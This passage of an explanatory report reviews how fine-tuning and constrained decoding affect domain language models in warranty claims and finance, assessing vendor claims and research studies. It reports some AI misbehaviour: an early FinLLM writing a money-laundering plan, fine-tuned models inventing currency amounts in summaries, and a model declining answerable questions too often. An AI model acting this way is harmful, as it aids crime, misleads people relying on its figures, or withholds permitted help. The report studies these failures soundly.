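Constrained decoding was available for open models long before the warranty study. In August 2024, the programmer Willison noted in *OpenAI* that tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp could already guarantee a format by controlling which tokens a model selects. That same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that constraints combined with training produced a 100% match with complex schemas on the company's own tests, compared with less than 40% for an older model. Constrained decoding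 could have given all three untuned models in the warranty study a perfect format score, but the DeepSeek base model might still have written "Corrective actions included:" followed by a line of useless rambling. The improvement in accuracy is therefore better evidence for fine-tuning than the improvement in format.

Constrained decoding can fix some content errors as well as format errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised every model to 100% valid output, from as low as 78.6%. On a receipt task, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, and requiring a number eliminated the error. But when a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint. The constraint didn't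 correct this because the schema accepted a single request as valid. Another model produced both requests and received full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Constraining a model's output format helps little when the format is already right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to other software. Adding a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid. For one Qwen model, it raised the share of calls in a valid format by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points.

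Constraining a model's output format can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights 200 requests to schedule meetings. When the format was described only in the prompt, every output was valid and 91.5% were correct. Under constrained decoding, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the failures had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept. Ray suggests that a rigid format keeps small models from working out the answer, and recommends letting the model solve the problem first and imposing the format afterwards. However, one of the three small models in the main test became more accurate under the constraint.

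Larger models have the same gap between format and content. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts from texts into records. Nearly all the records fitted their schemas, but the best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, and the best result on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American". The researchers' company also has a model in the ranking. An insurer that monitored only format would still have missed almost all of these errors.

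The format guarantee depends on the software. *DConstrain* (2026) identified 124 schemas for which XGrammar, one of the two programs in Chavan's test, accepted text that violated the original schema. Providers' constrained modes can also fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 documents. Switching on the constrained modes reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas. No model produced a valid record for company filings with 369 fields, with or without constraints. A one-line repair proposal is far simpler, so an insurer could reasonably expect the guarantee to hold, but should still run a separate format check.

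### How often the content is wrong

Mo and colleagues attributed some of the fine-tuned model's errors to the recorded corrections, which were sometimes ambiguous. They built a cleaner subset of claims, which GPT-4o-mini selected and people then checked. The fine-tuned model was 92.0% accurate on this subset, compared with 64.3% to 71.2% for the other models.

The model made 37 errors on the 200 claims, so it could score 92.0% on the subset only if the subset left out at least 23 of those errors. If those 23 records were too poor to serve as references, the higher figure is the fairer estimate of the model's skill. But a language model made the first selection and may have favoured claims that are easy for language models. Adjusters also have to handle messy claims. For planning, 81.5% is the safer figure, and its interval implies roughly 13,700 to 24,500 unacceptable proposals in every 100,000.

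Mo and colleagues claim in the abstract that the fine-tuned model substantially outperforms commercial models, but their human-scored comparison includes only the open models in the table. They compared it with five commercial models using an automatic measure on 1,500 claims. The measure converts the proposed and recorded repairs into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. The fine-tuned model passed the similarity threshold on 79.1% of claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 68.5% and GPT-5.2 on 47.2%. This measure probably favours a model that has learned the technicians' phrasing from past claims. GPT-4o-mini also scored well above the newer GPT-5.2, which the researchers take as evidence that size matters less than specialist training. Differences in wording could also explain that result, and human scores would be needed to tell which explanation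 is right.

To study the remaining errors, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score the fine-tuned model's proposals for 1,500 claims and inspected the 81 that scored below 0.8:

- 19 described the recorded repair in different words.
- 16 named a broader or narrower component, such as the sunroof assembly instead of the roof track and shade.
- 17 left out a repair, such as a heater hose that the shop had replaced along with the engine.
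- 6 had the right part but the wrong action, such as replacing a timing cover that needed resealing.
- 23 named the wrong part, such as the oil cooler instead of the oil filter adapter.

The true number of errors is probably much higher than the 81 that GPT-4o-mini flagged, which is 5.4% of the 1,500 claims. Human reviewers failed 18.5% of the claims they checked. If that rate held for all 1,500, about 278 would have failed, and the automatic similarity measure put about 314 below its threshold. The researchers conclude that no single type of error dominates, but they based this on the errors flagged by GPT-4o-mini, a lenient judge.

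The required format also leaves no place for "not enough information". The 100% score for usable outputs means that the model proposed a repair for all 200 claims. The cleaning program had dropped incomplete claims, so the training data contained few claims that nobody could resolve from the text. Adding an "unknown" option would be a partial remedy. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that extracts data from injury claims. It includes an "unknown" option for some fields and requires the model to cite evidence for each value, but they concede that such controls "cannot fully prevent coherent-but-incorrect extractions".

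### Learning from past repairs

Tyre claims provide the clearest example of what the model learned from the records. American safety guidance generally treats a puncture in a tyre's sidewall as beyond repair. Mo and colleagues found 2,953 claims whose wording indicated sidewall damage, of which only 4 recorded a repair instead of a replacement. The prompted DeepSeek model proposed a repair in 262 of these claims and Qwen in 65, perhaps because general advice on the web says punctures can often be patched. The fine-tuned model proposed only one, which is a real safety improvement, although a fixed rule to replace every such tyre would have disagreed with only four records. The totals also don't show whether the model can recognise an exception, and its one proposed repair could match at most one of the four recorded.

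In the tyre claims, past practice agreed with the safety guidance. Where the two differ, SFT trains the model to follow past practice. If repair shops routinely replace timing covers that only need resealing, because the insurer pays, the model will learn to propose replacement. The reference answer will also be replacement, and the annotators will give the proposal full marks. Accuracy here means agreement with past claims, so copying a bad habit raises the score. The same happens when repair standards change but the old claims remain in both the training and test data.

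The researchers acknowledge that many records contain a well-formed adjuster's note or unfinished diagnosis rather than a repair, and that no reliable bulk method can remove them all. To find mistakes the model learned from the records, an insurer could ask independent engineers to assess a sample of claims without seeing the recorded repairs, then compare the model's answers with theirs.

### Why an adjuster makes the decision

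Mo and colleagues limited the model to proposing a repair because, they argue, a model that went straight from the claim to a financial figure would be a black box and difficult to validate. An adjuster can read a proposed repair and compare it with the complaint and the cause, and the step fits the order in which adjusters already work. Separating the repair proposal from the financial calculations also lets actuaries test each part on its own. The insurer can run the model on its own computers, which keeps customers' data in-house and lets the insurer control which version is in use.

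This arrangement relies on adjusters to catch wrong proposals. The researchers had not yet deployed the system, so they have no figures on how often adjusters would do so. A wrong part may be obvious from the stated cause, but an omission is harder to spot because the line looks complete. The researchers are particularly worried about omissions because they plan to add later steps that estimate labour, parts and the money the insurer should set aside. If an adjuster approves the engine replacement without noticing the missing heater hose, all of those estimates could be too low.

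## Finance models sold as reliable: FinLLM, Titan and Glia

The warranty study gives an insurer enough detail to estimate the number of wrong repairs. Companies that sell language models to banks usually publish less. Aveni and Titan, which build models for financial firms, report that their models beat general-purpose ones on benchmarks. Glia, which supplies chat and voice assistants to banks, offers a contractual guarantee against hallucinations, which are statements supported by neither the source material nor the facts. But a benchmark score depends on the questions the tester chose, and a guarantee mainly settles who pays after a mistake, so a bank still has to find out how often the system will give its own customers a wrong answer.

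### BloombergGPT and the general models

Bloomberg, the financial data company, was early to adopt specialised training. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described a model with 50 billion weights that they trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. They argued that general models could not replace specialised ones, and reported that BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks by significant margins.

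OpenAI's GPT-4 soon did better on most of the same tests. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with BloombergGPT's published scores and with those of small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. The scores below are F1 percentages, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

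| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of financial training, because GPT-4 was probably much larger. The last column is more useful to a bank. Models trained on the exact task beat both large models at classifying headlines and finding names, but lost to GPT-4 on questions that required several steps of arithmetic. Their scores also depended heavily on the training text. The small model that scored 82.7 on names had been trained on similar agreements, and the same type of model scored only 17.2 after training on general text.

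General models have improved a great deal since then. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), a set of finance tests published in May, also reports scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on older public benchmarks. The model scored 90.9% on ConvFinQA, the test in the last row of the table, and 95.9% on TAT-QA, which asks about tables and text in financial reports. Li and colleagues had put human experts at 89.4% on ConvFinQA, though the comparison is rough because the two papers may differ in prompts and scoring. *MultiFinBen* (2026) describes most existing finance tests as largely saturated, so a supplier has little room left to show an advantage on them over the best general models.

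Specialised systems can still outperform general models on narrower tasks. *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) compares Claude 4.5 with two versions of SOLO, a mortgage agent, on questions about loan application data. Claude scored 71%, the deployed version of SOLO 84% and a newer test version 89%. An agent's score depends on its software and tools as well as its model, so SOLO's lead is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps. The newer version also tended to leave transactions out of its answers, the kind of mistake that worried the warranty researchers.

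### How Aveni trained FinLLM

Aveni is a British company whose products analyse calls between financial advisers and their clients. In late 2024, it began work with Lloyds Banking Group and Nationwide on FinLLM, a family of models for UK finance. Aveni's *Building FinLLM-M*, published in February 2026, describes a version in four sizes, from 3 to 24 billion weights. Unlike Bloomberg, Aveni started with models others had trained, then continued pre-training them before SFT.

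Continued pre-training uses the same loss as the original pre-training, computed over every token of a document. A model trained this way on thousands of loan agreements assigns higher probabilities to their vocabulary and usual clauses. But the agreements contain no customer questions or approved replies, so this stage gives the model little practice at answering borrowers, and SFT has to provide it.

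Aveni's corpus for this stage contained roughly 16 billion tokens, 60% general and 40% from finance. The financial portion, about 6.4 billion tokens, was less than 2% of Bloomberg's total. Aveni used a classifier to find financial documents in large public collections. *FinLLM* (Birch, 2025) explains that a large Llama model labelled sample texts and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the labels, with an F1 score of 0.893 on a reference set. Aveni included general text to prevent over-specialisation, since weight changes that help a model with company filings can damage its existing abilities. The general text included mathematics problems rewritten as short programs and as conversations, because Aveni found that these helped with financial tasks. Aveni also added example instructions and answers to the corpus to smooth the transition to SFT.

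Birch, Aveni's chief scientist, says the training has two phases. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, rises to a plateau in the first phase and falls gradually in the second, called annealing. Aveni then blends the weights of different versions of the model. It trained the 2026 family on passages of up to 16,384 tokens but configured the models to accept about 256,000, roughly 16 times as many. A bank that wants to feed in a customer's entire file should test the model on inputs that long.

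Aveni compared models that had gone through continued pre-training and annealing before SFT with base models that went straight to SFT on the same instructions. The extra training helped consistently, but the average improvement was typically under 1%. Multi-turn conversations and reasoning over tables benefited more reliably. The average gain was probably small partly because the base models had already seen plenty of public financial text, such as company filings and regulators' guidance.

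The instruction data made a larger difference. Aveni expanded its SFT set from about 250,000 to 425,000 examples, and instruction-following scores rose by more than nine percentage points. Nearly every category improved, but summarisation, which Aveni's customers want for their calls, did not. Aveni concluded that data quality and relevance matter more than model size. However, it had enlarged the set partly by lowering the score an example needed on the financial classifier, which lets in examples less clearly about finance, so the improvement could equally have come from having more data.

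Aveni's earlier post, *Aligning LLMs to Financial Services* (July 2025), gives more detail on SFT. Financial examples made up a fixed 25% of the mix, and general instructions, tables and mathematics made up the rest. Aveni trained all the weights because LoRA, the less compute-intensive method that the warranty researchers used, had made its model unstable. Compared with the first version of FinLLM, scores rose from 0.48 to 0.51 on Aveni's general finance tests and from 0.61 to 0.62 on questions from British financial planning exams and guides to an analysts' qualification.

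### FinLLM's benchmark lead

Aveni reports that, after SFT, every model in its 2026 family beat equivalent external models on finance benchmarks, often by 10 percentage points or more. Continued pre-training contributed little, so most of that lead must come from SFT. Some of it may reflect familiarity with the style of the tests, because both Aveni's instruction set and its benchmark suite, AveniBench, draw on open datasets. A 14-billion-weight model can also beat others of its size but lose to a much larger one, which a bank could buy instead.

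Klimaszewski, Chen and colleagues (2025) published part of the suite in *AveniBench*. Its eight datasets cover skills such as numerical reasoning, summarisation and dialogue. All six researchers worked for Aveni. They ranked GPT-4o first among 20 models, which did not include FinLLM.

Their results also show how much a score depends on the test's design. GPT-4o correctly answered only 17.0% of the questions from FinQA, a dataset that requires calculations from company reports. Li and colleagues had reported 68.8% for the older GPT-4 on the same dataset, or 78.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Klimaszewski and colleagues used a different selection of questions, told GPT-4o to answer directly and compared its numbers with the reference answers. A model that does better when it writes out its working will seem weaker than it is under those conditions. A claimed lead of 10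 points is therefore hard to interpret without the prompts and scoring rules for both models.

Aveni's *A Year of FinLLM* (2025) reports an average safety score of 62.3 for a FinLLM model with 7 billion weights, slightly below the 63.7 of Qwen 2.5, an open general model of the same size. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised FinLLM's score to 67.7, and a version with safety training reached 69.4. But Aveni acknowledged in August 2025 that FinLLM slightly underperformed on tests of bias, and in February 2026 it still expected some bias categories to need further training with human feedback.

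In one of Aveni's examples, a user asks how to launder money through NatWest without detection. The first FinLLM wrote a step-by-step plan and then noted that the plan was illegal. The safety-trained version refused, but then offered "legal financial advice". Aveni itself flagged this offer, because UK rules distinguish regulated advice from general guidance. The model's owner might not have permission to provide regulated advice.

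### FinLLM on client calls

Aveni has also tested FinLLM on tasks from its own products, which are closer to what a customer would buy. The first task is to find signs in call transcripts that a client is vulnerable, for example because of illness or debt. FinLLM found 93% of these signs and GPT-4o found 67%. 68% of FinLLM's flags were correct, compared with 72% of GPT-4o's. Missing a vulnerable client is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so FinLLM's higher detection rate is an advantage, provided that staff have time to check the extra flags. Aveni doesn't state how many calls it used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 93%.

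The second task is to fill in a "fact find", the record of a client's income, spending and assets that an adviser needs before recommending anything. Aveni's *Robust LLM Evaluations for Financial Fact Finds* (2026) gives results for 92 call summaries. One language model extracted the facts into a table, and another checked each field against the adviser's own client records.

| Model | Field accuracy | Unusable tables, out of 92 |
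|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 0 |
| FinLLM 24B, finance instructions | 53.7% | 2 |
| FinLLM 24B, with extraction examples | 62.5% | 5 |
| FinLLM 7B, finance and table instructions | 49.9% | 58 |
| FinLLM 7B, with extraction examples | 63.7% | 2 |

With financial training alone, both FinLLM models performed worse than GPT-4o. They outperformed it only after Aveni added training examples of information extraction, including invented clients with matching summaries and tables. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which training for the exact task helped more than training on the broader field. The comparison is also dated, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

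Formatting errors still made 5 of the 24-billion-weight model's 92 tables unusable (5.4%, with a 95% interval from about 2.3% to 12.1%). Constrained decoding could prevent most of these failures, but it would not correct the amounts in the tables. The model got 19.0% of income amounts and 13.6% of spending amounts right, slightly below GPT-4o on both. Aveni recommends the model because it beats GPT-4o on almost every field, but the exceptions include these income and spending amounts, which are the figures an adviser most needs.

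The test is part of the explanation. Advisers add details to their records later from other sources, so many amounts in those records do not appear in the summary the model received. A bank should want the model to leave those fields blank, but scoring against the adviser's records counts a blank as a miss and would count a lucky guess as correct.

Aveni therefore ran a separate check of whether the summary supported each extracted row. GPT-4o had the highest share of fully supported rows, at 48% for income, 33% for spending and 44% for assets. The two FinLLM models in this check ranged from 21% to 43%. However, they had fewer income and spending rows with little or no support. For spending, these made up 14% to 18% of FinLLM's rows and 26% of GPT-4o's. Even 14% is high for a record that will inform financial advice.

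The published tables cover more models than Aveni's manual evaluation did, so they appear to contain the automatic scores, which Aveni itself considers insufficient for approving a model for production. It is also unclear how far FinLLM had replaced the general model. In November 2025 Aveni wrote that it had put FinLLM into this step of the product, but the 2026 case study describes a production system that still uses an external model, with a person verifying the facts. Lloyds and Nationwide helped validate outputs during development, but *A Year of FinLLM* contains no error rates from either bank's own use.

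### Titan's accuracy and faithfulness scores

Titan, an American company that launched in October 2025, sells what it calls banking-native models. In a March press release, Titan (2026) claimed 76% answer accuracy for its models, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 47% for Gemini. On a second measure, answer correctness, it claimed 82% for its models, 70% for ChatGPT and 66% for Gemini. Titan doesn't say in the release which questions it used, how many there were, or which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini it tested.

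The scores come from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. It grades answers against a reference and can give partial credit, so a score of 76% doesn't mean 76% of the answers were right. Titan also reports that its answers won 68.6% of comparisons with GPT's, 64.3% with Claude's and 85.4% with Gemini's, and infers that a compliance officer would usually prefer them. Preference is a poor substitute for accuracy here, because a reviewer may well prefer a detailed answer with an error to a brief one that is correct.

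Titan acknowledges that the general models scored higher on faithfulness, but gives no figures. Faithfulness is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support. Titan says this is because the measure penalises correct banking knowledge that is absent from the passages, and that the best answer often needs such knowledge.

This is plausible, but hallucination could produce the same score. Suppose the retrieved passage states only that the bank charges no fee for early repayment, and the model replies that there is no fee and that the customer must give 28 days' notice. The passage supports one of the two claims, so faithfulness is 50% whether the notice period is real or invented. To tell these apart, Titan's evaluators would have to check the unsupported claims against the law and the bank's policies and publish how many were true. Until then, a bank can't tell whether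 the lower score reflects expertise or made-up rules. Even if the notice period is real, the bank's staff would have no retrieved passage to check it against.

Backbase, another supplier of banking software, instead trained its model to reply "I don't know" when the passages don't contain the answer. Backbase (2026) did this by making 22% of the training examples unanswerable. *FinRAG-12B*, the paper on this model, reports that it gave that reply 12% of the time, compared with 4.3% for its base model and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. The paper treats the base model's rate as unsafe and GPT-4.1's as excessive. The overall rates can't establish this, because they don't show whether each model declined the right questions. But the experiment does show that SFT can change how often a model declines to answer, if the training set includes unanswerable questions.

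Titan's chief executive, Arjun Sirrah, said in Tearsheet's *Titan’s banking-native AI bet* that the platform sends tasks to leading general models as well as its own, and that people make the final decisions. The 76% therefore describes one component of the service. The accuracy of the whole service also depends on which model handles a task and how often the reviewer catches a mistake.

### What Glia guarantees

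In March 2026, Glia (2026) announced that it would offer its more than 700 bank and credit union clients a contractual guarantee that its platform would not show hallucinations to their customers. It can make this offer because the service it described uses a language model only to interpret the customer's question, then replies with text that the bank has already approved.

A bank could do the same with the loan reply. It would store the approved sentence saying that the bank will not charge a fee for early repayment, and let the model decide when a customer is asking about this. The software sends the stored sentence without sampling, so the word "not" cannot drop out. Staff can review every possible reply in advance, which they cannot do with a model that writes its own.

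The model can still select the wrong approved reply. If a customer asks about repaying a joint loan after a bereavement and the model selects the standard reply, that reply may be false in the customer's situation. Glia's *Three AI Safety Questions* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident, wrong response that invents information without a basis in fact or in the institution's data. An approved reply sent to the wrong customer, or one that the bank forgot to update, would probably not meet that definition.

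Glia reports that its system understands more than 92% of inquiries, which leaves fewer than 8,000 in every 100,000 that it does not understand. Passing those customers to an employee is safe, but sending them the nearest approved reply may not be. Glia's announcements don't include the share of customers who receive a reply to a different question. AveniBench gives a rough idea of the difficulty. In one of its datasets, GPT-4o correctly matched 96.4% of 3,080 banking queries to the customer's purpose. That is about 3,600 errors in every 100,000 queries, before any safeguard such as asking the customer to confirm.

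In July Glia (2026) introduced a choice of three modes, which a bank can set topic by topic:

- Strict Mode sends replies exactly as approved. This is the mode for which Glia states that the guarantee applies.
- Rephrase Mode rewords an approved reply to suit the customer's language and situation.
- Compose Mode writes new replies from policy documents, product information and other material that the bank has designated.

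Glia says that Rephrase Mode never adds information beyond the approved source and that Compose Mode stays within the bank's material. But both modes generate text, and a rephrased reply can reverse a policy by dropping one word, without adding anything. In its July announcement, Glia links the guarantee only to Strict Mode. A bank that wants to use the other two modes should assume the guarantee excludes them unless its contract includes them.

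The guarantee is in section 2.5 of Glia's Master Services Agreement. In its public descriptions, Glia does not specify how a bank would prove a breach, what compensation the bank would receive or whether that compensation is capped. Glia does claim that accountability transfers to it if something goes wrong. It can cover the financial loss, but the bank remains answerable to its regulator and customers.

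### An independent test of "hallucination-free" tools

Legal research companies made similar promises a few years earlier. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. The team, mostly from Stanford, wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance so that none could be dropped after seeing the answers. They reviewed every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

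The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, including refusals and answers without proper sources, so a buyer could not judge its usefulness from its hallucination rate alone.

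All three products relied on retrieval, so the study is not evidence about SFT. They hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval, so the suppliers had a real improvement to advertise, but they overstated it. The figures describe products from the first half of 2024 and don't show how current versions perform. The questions were also designed to expose weaknesses, so the error rate in a law firm's everyday use may have been lower. With only a little over 200 questions, the 17% figure has a 95% interval from about 12% to 23%.

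In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, and a link to it would have worked, so a vendor can keep its promise of linked citations while its tool gives a wrong legal answer. Similarly, a bank's assistant can send an approved sentence about a fee that the bank has since changed.

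Magesh and colleagues had to work around closed systems with restrictive terms of use, but a bank can insist on test access before it signs a contract. It can write its own questions, including some whose answers are not in its documents. Staff who did not choose the supplier can then mark the replies.

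## When financial fine-tuning makes a model invent figures

Questions that the bank's documents can't answer are especially important in a supplier test, because fine-tuning on financial text can make a model much more likely to invent figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small general model on finance-style examples and tested it by having it summarise company texts that contained no amounts of money. Invented amounts appeared in 1 of 120 summaries before the training and 116 of 120 after it.

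### Training on financial style

The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion weights that could already follow instructions. Li and Liu applied QLoRA to its attention layers only and made a single pass through the training data. They produced three versions that matter here:

- The style model learned from about 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and lists of risk factors.
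- The arithmetic model learned from the same kind of examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, about 3,500 in all.
- The control learned from 3,500 style examples, to show whether the amount of training explained any difference between the other two.

The test set had 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Half the texts in each group contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The other half had none, although some gave percentages. A faithful summary of a text without absolute figures has none either, so these texts test whether a model invents them.

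A program searched the summaries for three kinds of unsupported statement. Currency amounts, such as "USD 1.3 billion", are the easiest to detect. Bare quantities, such as "3.3 billion", lack a currency marker, so the program has to extract the number and look for it in the source. Implied claims, such as "revenue increased", contain no number, and checking them requires some understanding of their meaning. The table shows the share of summaries in which the program flagged an invented currency amount.

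| Model | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts | All 240 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Style model | 96.7% | 69.2% | 82.5% |
| Arithmetic model | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The control scored 64.6% over all the texts.

### How far to trust the percentages

The base model's 11.7% is misleading. Li and Liu checked the flagged summaries and found that the model had correctly copied amounts from real filings, but in a format such as "$X million" that triggered the detector. Texts without amounts avoid this problem because they contain no figures to copy. On those texts, the 95% interval is 0.1% to 4.6% for the base model and 91.7% to 98.7% for the style model, so chance cannot explain the difference.

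The appendix reports that two annotators independently checked outputs for 50 of the texts. Li and Liu measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 for currency amounts, 0.66 for bare quantities and 0.45 for implied claims. On texts without amounts, the annotators agreed on every currency judgement. Where they agreed, the program missed only 1 of 88 invented currency amounts and raised seven false alarms, six of them on the base model's outputs. But it missed almost half of the bare quantities and implied claims, so its rates for those two kinds are of little use.

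The paper also has errors in its reporting. The abstract gives 98% for the arithmetic model, but the tables give 90.8%. The paper reports the base model's 15 flagged summaries out of 240 as 5.4%, when the correct figure is 6.3%. The appendix bases its agreement scores on 200 judgements of each kind, but the counts in its error analysis add up to 150. These errors could not account for most of the 116 invented amounts, but they are a reason to rely only on the large differences.

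One of the smaller differences supports a main conclusion of the paper, that arithmetic training makes fabrication worse. The overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the entire increase came from the 80 synthetic texts with amounts, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76. On the 80 excerpts from real filings, they fell from 72 to 62. The experiment shows that arithmetic training failed to restore the model's restraint about inventing figures, but it is weak evidence that such training further worsens summaries of real documents.

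The control doesn't establish that the content of the extra training, rather than its volume, caused the increase. Li and Liu argue that it does, because the control's rate was lower, at 64.6%. But in all 27 synthetic cases they inspected, the control had repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, and a summary that repeats a correct sentence has little room for an invented amount. Li and Liu accept that this distorts the comparison with the style model but maintain that it doesn't affect the comparison with the arithmetic model. Both comparisons use the same 64.6%, so the repetition distorts both.

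### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of the arithmetic model's summaries and in none of the style model's. The style model wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. Li and Liu call this template injection. The base model produced none of these amounts.

In one example, the source reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts. The base model's summary kept the 142%. The style model reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a fall in operating income. The arithmetic model also reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. Someone who had not read the source would find nothing odd in either of these last two summaries.

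The training loss probably explains this. If most of the approved summaries include a sentence about cash flow, SFT makes that sentence probable after any input. Once the model has written "operating cash flow of USD", a number has to follow. If the source contains no suitable number, the most probable digits are those common in training, and greedy decoding, which Li and Liu used, selects them every time. Sampling would probably have produced more varied amounts, which would be harder to spot. Li and Liu did not trace the amounts back to particular training examples, so this explanation is untested.

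The style model looked like an improvement on extraction tests. On a five-point automatic scale, its score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summarisation. Each score comes from only ten samples. Still, a bank that tested extraction alone could easily have approved this model. Calculation also improved separately from restraint. Another version, trained only on calculations, solved 32% of 50 problems to within 1%, while the base model solved none.

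The percentages probably won't hold for other systems. Mistral's model is small and dates from 2023, and Li and Liu acknowledge that larger models may keep more of their tendency not to invent figures. The study's synthetic training texts were probably also more uniform than a bank's real documents, which would encourage the model to memorise phrases. But the failure also occurred on real documents, where the style model invented amounts for 36 of the 40 filing excerpts that contained none.

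A firm can cheaply repeat the useful part of the experiment by running its model on inputs with the figures removed, both before and after fine-tuning. Li and Liu suggest considering a model for deployment if fewer than 5% of its outputs contain invented currency amounts. The firm should set a stricter limit, because theirs could still allow almost 5,000 faulty summaries in every 100,000.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

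Suppose a bank launches a loan with a £75 early repayment fee and writes hundreds of approved replies that quote the fee. The fee was not in the base model's training data, so SFT must teach the model a new fact as well as a style of reply. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) investigates how learning new facts affects the ones a model already has.

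The researchers used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions not in the training data.

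The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it reproduced every training answer, but test accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. Accuracy fell much further when all the training facts were unknown. On questions the base model had answered reliably, it dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

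Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a linear equation:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known facts the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the researchers' training runs. By this equation, fitting an unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than fitting a known one raises it. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

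Gekhman later co-wrote a study that explains the effect differently, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reproduced the effect on two Qwen models and a Llama model. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Using LoRA did little to prevent the drop.

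To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the city-like names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused errors in both cases. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the model. A bank's products often have similar names, so they could be prone to this interference, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

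Neither study fully explains the memorised amounts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, unknown facts did little harm until the model had seen the data several times, but Li and Liu trained for one pass. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers blocked almost all learning of new facts and largely preserved the old ones. Li and Liu also trained only attention layers, through added matrices, and their model still invented amounts. Lost knowledge therefore seems a less likely cause than the model having learned a pattern of what a financial summary contains.

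*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two earlier findings that fit this case better. Fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the unfamiliar examples from their training. Learning new answers also made models more likely to produce those answers, even in irrelevant contexts. The appearance of "USD 1011 million" in a summary of an unrelated company looks much like the second effect.

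### Why training and tests reward guessing

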